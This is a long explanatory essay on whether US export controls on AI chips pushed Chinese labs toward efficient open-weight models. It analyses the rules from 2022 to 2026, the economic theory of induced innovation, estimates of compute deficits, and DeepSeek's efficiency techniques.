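# Did chip export controls push Chinese AI labs toward efficient open-weight models?

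## The chip controls, open weights and the claim that links them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips best suited to building and running AI. Over the same period, a handful of Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Alibaba (through its Qwen team), Moonshot and Z.ai, became the main publishers of strong AI models that anyone can download. According to a popular account, the chip shortage led engineers to get more out of each chip and led companies that could not compete on scale to give their models away. If that account is right, the controls have helped spread powerful AI, even though some people defend them as a way to keep it in few hands.

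### Compute, training and open weights

The AI models discussed here are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. Software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly, repeating this across trillions of words. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both training and inference mainly involve multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) became the standard hardware for both because they can perform thousands of these multiplications at once, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* explains (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

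Compute is the amount of calculation a lab uses for either job, measured in operations or chip-hours. Two labs can use the same compute and produce models of very different quality because one has better methods or cleaner data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute.

Training and inference also depend on different parts of the hardware. A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so the speed of the links between chips matters a lot. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can read the model's weights from its memory. American rules have limited different properties at different times, so the chips Chinese labs could lawfully buy had different strengths in different years.

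An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, whether or not the lab also publishes its data and training code. Most leading American labs instead keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. A government order can make a lab switch off a model it hosts, but not the copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American lab Anthropic that it needed licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

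Running an open-weight model can take a lot of hardware, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, just holding it in memory takes about twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips.

### What Washington restricted, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls. It formally bans very little but requires exporters to get a licence. Until 2026, it reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which comes close to a ban. Each rule set technical limits, and Nvidia, the dominant chip maker, then designed chips for China that fell just below them, known as export-compliant chips.

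The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The limits on chips took effect on 21 October. The package also covered supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could neither buy the best processors nor easily build its own. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a law firm's summary, gives the limit that mattered most in practice as a transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more. The controls applied only to chips that reached that rate and also passed a limit on calculation speed. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard training chips of the time, did both. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and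 H800, which calculated as fast as the originals but were legal because their links ran at about 400 gigabytes a second.

These chips stayed legal for about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, dropped link speed from the criteria and made total processing performance (TPP) the main test. TPP multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. The new threshold was 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that pack their performance into a small area, so the controls now covered the H800 as well as the H100. The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate.

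Nvidia responded with the H20, which the 2023 criteria did not restrict. Its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's, but its memory is larger and faster. It was a weak chip for training but a rather good one for inference.

The next round of rules, which the Bureau published on 5 December 2024 as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), dealt with China's ability to make its own AI chips. The rules restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside an AI processor, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. They also added about 140 companies to a trade blacklist. Finished chips that already contained high-bandwidth memory, like the H20, could still go to China.

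On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, by letter rather than through a published rule, that the H20 now needed an export licence. Nvidia disclosed this to investors the following week and warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and commitments it could no longer use. The policy lasted about three months, until mid-July, when Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences and it began applying for them.

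The United States then loosened the controls. President Trump said late in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could have the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers had to certify that American customers would face no delay, submit each shipment for independent testing in the United States, and keep total sales to China to no more than half the volume they sold for use in the United States. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer, faster chips. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times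 to 3.54 times.

Few of the chips arrived. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the first deliveries had reached ByteDance and Tencent by August, after a delay over Chinese licences. Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report of 18 November, says that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, while several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Beijing's restrictions suggest that US controls were not the only cause of China's chip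 scarcity in 2026.

All these rules governed where chips went and who bought them. Until 2026 a Chinese company could still rent time on advanced chips in somebody else's data centre, for example in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force from 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, which is a small cluster by current standards.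 Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommender systems that shops and social networks run. It also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

As of December 2026, a Chinese lab can lawfully use Chinese-made chips, the H200s and weaker imported chips that both governments allow, older chips it bought while they were legal, and rented capacity that is small or licensed. It is too soon to measure the effects of the November rule.

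### Two different reasons for the controls

Officials have been fairly consistent about their aims, which all concern the position of one state relative to another. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. A year later it added that American national security requires leadership in science and technology, and that China wanted advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the United States militarily. The H200 rule of January 2026 also starts from the need to maintain "technological superiority".

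The non-proliferation rationale, which comes mostly from researchers outside government, is to limit how many actors can build or use dangerous AI. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, saw the 2022 and 2023 controls as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips (quoted in Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Belfield proposes building on them with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

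The comparison with nuclear material rests on the physical characteristics of chips. Ansari lists three properties that the literature on governing AI through compute relies on. Compute is detectable, because a big training run needs a building full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can stop a buyer from getting advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. The argument built on these properties is that the most dangerous abilities will appear first in models that take enormous compute to train, and that a few governments can decide who accumulates the necessary chips because only a few firms design and manufacture them. If fewer actors have large clusters, fewer can create such a model, which leaves fewer to watch, deter or bargain with.

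*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known version of the idea. It makes non-proliferation one of three parts of a national policy, alongside deterrence and competitiveness. The non-proliferation part focuses more on rogue actors such as terrorists than on rival great powers. It calls for chip controls to be combined with security around model weights and safeguards within the models.

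The two reasons, preserving the American lead and non-proliferation, are easy to confuse because the same rule can serve both. If a Chinese lab matched the best American one and kept its weights closed, the American lead would be gone, but only one more actor would hold such a model. If an American lab published the weights of its best model, the United States would still have the best lab in the world, but non-proliferation would have failed completely for that model. The conditions in the H200 rule fit the first purpose much better than the second. A cap at half of domestic sales protects the ratio of chips between the two countries but does little to limit how many Chinese companies can train a powerful model.

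One American rule tried to control weights as well as chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week, combined worldwide chip licensing with a new control on the weights of certain advanced models. The weight control covered only closed-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

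Published weights are harder to control than chips. Chips are hard to manufacture and training runs are hard to hide, but a published file is very easy to copy. Once a lab releases its weights, nobody can recall them, even though training them required scarce chips that governments can control. The non-proliferation rationale for chip controls can hold only if the labs that publish weights stay far enough behind the frontier (the most capable models at a given date), or if running the published models still takes hardware that the wrong people cannot get.

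### The argument that the controls backfired

The suspicion that the controls were backfiring became widespread in January 2025, when DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models performed nearly as well as leading American models at a small fraction of the reported cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on 29 January, argued that American companies had so much compute that they felt little pressure to use it well, while Chinese engineers could not "brute-force" their way to good models by adding more chips and so looked for ways to train efficiently. It said that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls "may actually be accelerating" the progress they were supposed to impede. It also predicted that China would eventually make its own advanced chips, and would then have both the hardware and the habit of using it efficiently.

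The commentary acknowledged its main uncertainty by making the argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures and mentioning the suspicion, then unsubstantiated, that the company had more compute than it had disclosed. It also lists a "robust black market" in controlled chips and the ease of renting compute abroad as weaknesses of the controls. Both did weaken the controls, but they also weaken the argument, because the better those routes worked, the less scarcity there was to push labs toward efficiency.

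The other difficulty is that controls can make a lab more efficient without speeding up its progress. Roughly, what a lab can achieve depends on its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. If controls leave a lab with a third of the compute it would have had without them, they speed it up only if they also make it more than three times as efficient as it would have been. A smaller gain only partly makes up for the lost compute. DeepSeek's results were good evidence that a lab could do impressive work on limited hardware, but they could not show what DeepSeek would have done with more, and Brookings did not try to estimate it.

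The commentary also did not explain why DeepSeek gave its models away. It described them as open-source and quoted an investor's praise for the "gift to the world", but its causal argument was only about training. Later versions of the backfire story have tended to attribute the open releases to the chip controls too, but it takes a separate argument to show that a lab that learns to economise will also publish its models.

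### Three claims in one

The story combines three claims. The efficiency claim is that chip limits made Chinese labs more efficient than they would otherwise have been. The openness claim is that chip limits caused those labs to release their weights. The spread claim is that the releases gave many more people access to near-frontier capability.

None of these implies another. A lab short of chips could find better training methods but keep both the methods and the weights to itself to protect its advantage, in which case the efficiency claim would hold and the openness claim would not. Or a lab might train no more efficiently than anyone else, but lack the chips to serve millions of customers and publish its weights so that other companies could run the model on their own machines. Chip limits would then explain the openness without having made anyone more efficient.

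The spread claim does not depend on why the models were released. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight releases before Moonshot, Alibaba and others took the lead. Meta had no trouble buying chips. If it had remained the main publisher of strong open models, capability could have spread just as widely without export controls playing any part. It is also possible that chip limits could have led Chinese labs to build efficient models and release their weights, but that capability still would not have spread, because the models lagged too far behind or too few people had the hardware to run them.

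People who care about safety are interested in the conclusion that the controls defeat their own non-proliferation purpose, which requires all three claims to be true. If the efficiency claim is false, the controls still limit the quality of the models Chinese labs can release, and one would have to weigh weaker models available to more people against stronger models available to fewer. If the openness claim is false, the labs would have released their models anyway, and looser controls might have given them better models to release, in which case the controls help non-proliferation. If the spread claim is false, the releases are commercially interesting but do not give dangerous capabilities to many new people.

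A more modest complaint depends only on the spread claim. If near-frontier weights are freely available and people can run them, then restricting who may train such models protects less than advocates of the restrictions hoped, whatever led the Chinese labs to publish. Someone can accept this complaint and still reject the whole argument about scarcity and innovation. If correct, it is a reason to doubt that chip controls are enough to prevent proliferation, but not a reason to think that lifting them would reduce the number of people with access to dangerous AI.

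## What economic theory predicts when chips are scarce

The efficiency claim applies an old idea in economics called induced innovation. When an input gets more expensive, people work harder at inventing ways to use less of it. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, traces the idea to John Hicks, who wrote in 1932 that a change in prices spurs inventions "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". Suppose engineers could save a lab a million chip-hours, and their time costs $2 million. The project loses money if a chip-hour costs $1.50 but is well worth doing if it costs $4. Export controls work like a price rise even if the official price doesn't change, because a lab that cannot buy more chips has to take every extra chip-hour from some other use.

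Economic historians have explained the Industrial Revolution in this way. Robert Allen, whom Acemoglu cites, argued that the spinning jenny spread fast in Britain and slowly in France and India because only British wages were high enough to make the machine profitable.

But a shortage also shrinks the reward for invention. A method that saves a tenth of a lab's compute frees 20,000 chips at a lab with 200,000 but only 2,000 at a lab with 20,000, and the engineers cost about the same in both places. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) calls this the market size effect, and calls the incentive created by high prices the price effect. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily users can replace one input with another. If the scarce input is hard to replace, its price rises steeply and the price effect is stronger. If it is easy to replace,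 its price barely rises and inventors concentrate on the plentiful input. The market size effect gives American labs a strong reason to economise too, which Brookings overlooked when it argued that abundant compute left them under little pressure.

Those two effects determine which input new technology favours, but not whether scarcity produces more innovation overall. Acemoglu (2010) shows that scarcity of an input encourages technological advances if they lower that input's marginal product, meaning the extra output from one more unit of it, and discourages them if they raise it. A machine that replaces workers lowers the marginal product of labour, while a better tool for workers raises it. Acemoglu writes about labour but notes that the same mathematics applies to other inputs.

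Whether a chip shortage encourages a lab to work on efficiency depends on how the value of its model grows with the useful calculation behind it. If a better training method doubles what a lab gets from each chip, one more chip adds twice as much useful calculation, but the returns to that calculation diminish. Write *A* for algorithmic efficiency, *K* for chips and *V*(*AK*) for the value of the resulting model. A small rise in *A* changes the value of an extra chip in proportion to *V*′ + *AK*·*V*″. If value grows with the logarithm of *AK*, the two terms cancel, and scarcity neither encourages nor discourages work on efficiency. If value levels off faster than a logarithm, perhaps because the model is already good enough for its customers, scarcity encourages it. If value grows faster than a logarithm, perhaps because most of the revenue goes to whoever is slightly ahead, scarcity discourages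 it. So a lab that wants to sell cheap, adequate models has more reason to respond to a chip shortage by working on efficiency than a lab trying to build the most capable one.

Acemoglu also shows that in a competitive economy where each firm chooses its own technology, a small push toward a different technology adds nothing to net output, because the firm had already picked the best one available. This makes it harder to argue that the controls sped up Chinese progress. A lab could have done its efficiency work before it lost the chips, and presumably had found something better to do. The controls could leave it better off only if something had stopped it from choosing well. Its managers might have missed easy savings, or labs might have invested too little in finding new methods because most of the benefit would go to other labs that copied them. The second possibility is realistic in AI,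 but American labs can copy the methods too.

### The search for savings also takes chips

In AI research, a chip shortage probably raises the cost of finding a better method, which the argument so far has treated as fixed. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, often at several sizes, since a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that labs, including the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), spend most of their compute on experiments. In *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, Hampton (2025) describes a Chinese lab that was working on techniques similar to those in OpenAI's video generator Sora around the time Sora was released, but had only enough compute to apply them to clips a few seconds long.

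Estimates of how much this slows the search vary a lot. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes Ryan Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, progress would be about 2.1 times slower with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* guessed roughly the same figure and concluded that effective export controls would slow algorithmic research.

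Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute. They used data on how the mix of the two changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek as compute became cheaper relative to wages. In their first version, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can make up for much of the missing compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. Their second version measures compute by the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its largest models. The elasticity was then about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

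These results point in opposite directions, and there is too little data to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and had to assume that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training. The second version is also less bad for a lab with few chips than it looks. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, so a lab that trains smaller models can run as many as before, though it then learns what works at its own scale.

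That is a limitation because some methods help more as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. A lab confined to small runs might test such a method, see a modest gain and drop it. Even if it kept the method, it would benefit less than a lab with more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only a small part of a model's parameters for each piece of text. In Davidson's invented numbers, it saves about 10% in a small run and makes a very large one four times as efficient. Epoch AI's *How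 fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 among those that help more in larger runs.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides the best evidence that labs can develop new algorithms with little compute. Barnett listed 36 methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers used to develop each one. A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter took almost no compute because they rearrange the same mathematics to run faster and can be checked without training a whole model, though testing them may require many chips at once. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

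That conclusion seems too strong. Barnett counted published experiments, but labs also use compute on experiments that fail. Later tests at full scale often took more compute than the original work, and the compute used to develop new methods was growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. But Barnett points out that researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so past use overstates what they strictly need.

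Scarcity should therefore speed up the search for ways to save compute where researchers have many untested ideas and can test them with little compute, but slow it where gains appear only in large training runs. Epoch AI suggests that labs with few chips may also gamble on unusual methods that labs with more chips avoid, because they have less to lose from a failed training run.

### What an efficiency gain is worth

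Effective compute is a lab's chips multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. If an American lab has twenty times as many chips as an equally efficient Chinese lab, it has twenty times the effective compute. A gap of that size is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so those two spent, on average, less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did.

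How much time that deficit represents depends on how fast efficiency improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then uses three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, since Meta used the same recipe at different sizes within each generation. The paper attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier over time to better algorithms and data. Its central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

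At that rate, a twentyfold deficit equals ln 20 / ln 6, or about 1.7 years of progress. If scarcity makes the Chinese lab four times as efficient as the American one, the deficit in effective compute falls to fivefold, which equals ln 5 / ln 6, or about 0.9 years. The extra efficiency therefore removes about nine months of the lag, which is less than half of it.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from one, meaning no progress, to fifty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two to six. Epoch AI's best guess, which also covers the later stages of training, is ten, with an 80% interval from two to fifty.

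| Yearly gain in efficiency | Twentyfold deficit | After an extra fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 50 times | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

The calculation also leaves out growth in compute. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If both labs kept up that pace, their effective compute would grow thirtyfold a year, and the Chinese lab would reach each level only 0.9 years after the American one, or about six months after with the extra fourfold gain. If only the American lab kept it up, the deficit would widen fivefold every year and soon outweigh a one-time gain in efficiency.

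Another simplification is that both labs improve their methods at the same speed. By Greenblatt's formula, a lab with equal researchers and a twentieth of the research compute would make software progress nearly four times more slowly. The lab can avoid falling behind by copying others' methods, but working alone it would gain only about 1.6-fold a year while its rival gained sixfold, and would lose almost all of the fourfold advantage within a year.

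The American lab can copy too. If the Chinese lab publishes its fourfold improvement and the American lab adopts it, both have better models and the twentyfold deficit returns. Epoch AI doubts that copying favours chip-poor labs enough to offset even a tenfold gap. It expects distillation to help more, estimating with low confidence that it could cut the compute needed several-fold. Distillation also makes the efficiency claim harder to test, because a lab that trains on a rival's outputs will look efficient whether or not scarcity led it to develop better methods. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the compute in the final training run does not reflect everything that went into them. They also assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, so a lab limited to smaller runs may benefit less than the sixfold figure suggests.

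### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two ways that cheaper hardware and better algorithms affect the distribution of AI by lowering training costs. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model, so the actors with the largest budgets can also reach higher performance.

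Pilz and colleagues imagine a capability that requires a certain level of performance. As efficiency improves, the largest investor reaches it first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor has moved on to something better, so efficiency gains spread old capabilities without necessarily closing the gap between the largest investor and the others. The gap narrows if performance hits a ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful. It widens if the leaders keep their best methods secret or increase their spending faster than everyone else.

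This basic version of the model applies to actors who use only the models they train themselves. If a lab publishes its weights, that lab pays for training and everyone else needs only enough hardware for inference. The spread claim therefore depends on when the best-equipped lab willing to publish reaches a capability, which may be long before most actors could afford to train such a model themselves. Chip controls can delay that lab.

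### Why a chip-poor lab might give its model away

None of this explains why a lab would release its weights. The most promising link between scarcity and openness is inference, because a lab without enough chips to serve its customers can release the weights and let other companies run the model. The lab earns nothing directly from that, but it may gain a reputation, attract recruits and get free improvements from outside engineers. It gives up the revenue from being the only host, which is small if it could not have hosted much.

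As a hypothetical example, suppose customers want 100 units of inference from a lab's closed model, at a profit of 1 per unit. If the lab publishes the weights, competing hosts halve its profit per unit and reduce demand for its service to 40 units. A lab with enough chips to meet all demand earns 100 if it stays closed and 20 if it publishes, so publishing costs it 80. A lab that can serve only 10 units earns 10 if it stays closed and 5 if it publishes, so publishing costs it 5. If the indirect benefits of publishing are worth 20 to either lab, only the lab with few chips should publish.

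The result depends on prices. A closed model might be expensive if few customers can get it. If the chip-poor lab could make a profit of 3 per unit on its 10 units, it would earn 30 by staying closed. Publishing would then cost it 25, more than the indirect benefits are worth. The lab can charge that much only if customers have no similar alternative, so the argument for release is strongest for a lab with many close competitors.

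Instead of releasing its weights openly, a lab without chips could license them privately to a cloud company that has chips, and take a share of the revenue. Limited serving capacity explains why a lab would want other companies to run its model, but letting them do so for free needs another explanation, such as the publicity of an open release or foreign customers' reluctance to send their data to a Chinese company.

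A chip shortage also gives labs reasons to keep their models closed. If training compute is scarce, each finished model is harder to replace and more worth guarding. Richer rivals can study a published model, build on it and serve it at a scale its maker cannot match. Pilz and colleagues note that releasing a model also gives up the chance to charge fees or enforce rules on its use later, which matters to a lab that expects more chips next year. And if the whole country is short of chips, other Chinese companies may have little spare capacity to host the model, so much of the benefit of releasing it depends on hosts abroad.

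### Evidence that could contradict the theories

These arguments have consequences that one can check:

- If scarcity induced the efficiency gains, Chinese labs should have economised most on whatever the rules limited at the time, such as the links between H800 chips. It would count against the efficiency claim if they had adopted the same methods before the controls, or if American labs with plenty of chips had become just as efficient.
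- If a lack of experiments is the main constraint, Chinese labs should invent fewer methods when access to chips tightens and rely more on copying and distillation. A steady flow of original methods that pay off only in large runs would be evidence against this.
- If Pilz and colleagues are right, open models should keep improving while the best-equipped labs stay ahead. A lab that took a lasting lead with a small fraction of its rivals' compute, in an area where better models were still more useful, would be hard to reconcile with their account.
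- If limited serving capacity drives open releases, the labs with the fewest inference chips should publish the most, and labs should keep more of their best models closed as they get more chips. Releases by companies with large clouds of their own would need another explanation. So would releases from the period before April 2025, when Chinese labs could still lawfully buy the H20 for inference.

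## The efficiency methods in the labs' technical reports

If chip limits pushed Chinese labs toward efficiency, the technical reports they publish with their models should contain evidence of it. These reports describe the hardware, the methods and often the reasons for choosing them. A method that works around a weakness of an export-compliant chip is good evidence that the limits had this effect. Methods that save compute on any chip are weaker evidence, because a lab with plenty of chips would want them too. Other methods mainly make the finished model cheaper to run, and a lab may adopt those because it has many customers rather than because it has few chips.

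### DeepSeek-V2 and the memory cost of long texts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next one, each layer of the model compares the current token with every earlier token. For each earlier token, the layer needs a key, a list of numbers that shows how relevant that token is, and a value, a list of numbers that holds the information to carry forward. The software stores these keys and values in the key-value cache to avoid recalculating them at every step. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next one. When generating long texts, chips therefore often spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating.

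DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses this cache. DeepSeek used it again in V3, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the dimensions. Each layer has 128 attention heads, which make comparisons in parallel, and each head has its own 128-number key and 128-number value for every token. An ordinary cache would therefore store 128 × 256 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek multiplies the token's internal representation by a matrix that shrinks it to 512 numbers, and stores those with a 64-number key that records the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer.

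The model also learns matrices that can expand the 512 numbers back into keys and values, but the chip can skip that step. Let *c* be the compressed list, *U* the matrix that expands it into one head's key, and *q* the list that represents the current token. The relevance score is *q*·(*Uc*), which equals (*U*ᵀ*q*)·*c*, so the software can compute *U*ᵀ*q* once for the current token and compare the result directly with every compressed list.

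V3 has 61 layers and uses two bytes per number, so its cache takes 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives the same figure and compares it with 328 KB for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A 128,000-token document therefore takes about 9 GB of cache with V3 and 66 GB with Llama, and the latter would fill most of an H800's 80 GB of memory. The saving depends on the comparison, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts it at up to 93.3%, or about fifteenfold.

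Chip limits don't explain this method well. The H800 had as much memory as the H100, and the American rules of the time did not limit a chip's memory. Earlier methods had also shrunk the cache. *Key, Value, Compress* (2025) describes two of them, both published by Google researchers. In multi-query attention (2019), all heads share one set of keys and values. In grouped-query attention (2023), each group of heads shares a set.

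*NVFP4-MLA* (2026) shows that latent attention also does more calculation per byte read than grouped-query attention. The H20 has plentiful memory but limited computing power, so a lab designing its model around that chip would have wanted less calculation per byte.

### Many small experts

The other part of each layer processes each token separately and holds most of the model's parameters. In a dense model, every token uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model divides them into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. Google had trained large models of this kind by 2021. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and added shared experts that process every token. In most layers of V3, each token passes through one shared expert and 8 of 256 others picked by the router.

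DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion for each token, while V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

This only works if the router spreads the tokens fairly evenly. If it sends too many to one expert, the other chips have to wait for the one that holds it. Labs usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small positive or negative bias to each expert's routing score and adjusts it after every step according to how many tokens the expert received. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

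Taken alone, the H800's slow links were a reason to avoid mixture-of-experts. The design reduces calculation, which the H800 did as fast as the H100, but it requires more communication between chips, which the H800 did more slowly. V3 spreads the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly travel between chips.

Having too few chips is a better explanation. According to Zhao and colleagues, the type of network DeepSeek built could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek deployed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This is the most direct statement by DeepSeek's engineers that government rules limited the size of the cluster. With so few chips, a design that needs a tenth of the computation is very attractive, though a lab with more chips would want it too.

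### Working around the H800's slow links

The H800's links to other chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, against 900 for the H100. An H800 could therefore send 200 gigabytes a second to the other chips in its server. Each chip's network card carried 50 gigabytes a second to other servers.

DeepSeek's clearest response was to avoid tensor parallelism in training. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication among several chips, which have to combine their partial results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues write that it was inefficient with the H800's limited links. To fit the model in memory without it, DeepSeek had to save space in other ways, such as discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed.

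DeepSeek divided the model into 16 successive stages, each on its own group of chips. Sending tokens to their experts took about as long as the calculation, so a chip that did one after the other would calculate only about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches of text in from both ends of the sequence of stages. This lets a chip calculate for a batch moving forward through the model while data for a batch moving backward is in transit, and vice versa. DeepSeek reports that nearly all communication took place during calculation, though the method requires keeping two copies of the parameters. DualPipe also reduces the time chips are idle at the start and end of each step, so DeepSeek considers it useful even where communication is not a problem.

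DeepSeek also split the 256 experts into eight groups, one per server, and let the router send each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slower network between servers once for each server it is sent to, and faster links inside that server carry it to the right chips. Without this limit, a token whose eight experts sat on eight servers would cross the network eight times.

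Zhao and colleagues present this rule as a response to the H800, but it would be at least as useful on H100s. The rule sends data across the network once and then forwards it internally, which helps more when the internal link is much faster than the network card. The internal link is about four times as fast as the card on an H800, and nine times as fast on an H100 with the same card. The H800's slower internal links did affect the details. DeepSeek calculated that a token could use an average of 3.2 experts per server before those links became the bottleneck, and that number would have been higher on H100s.

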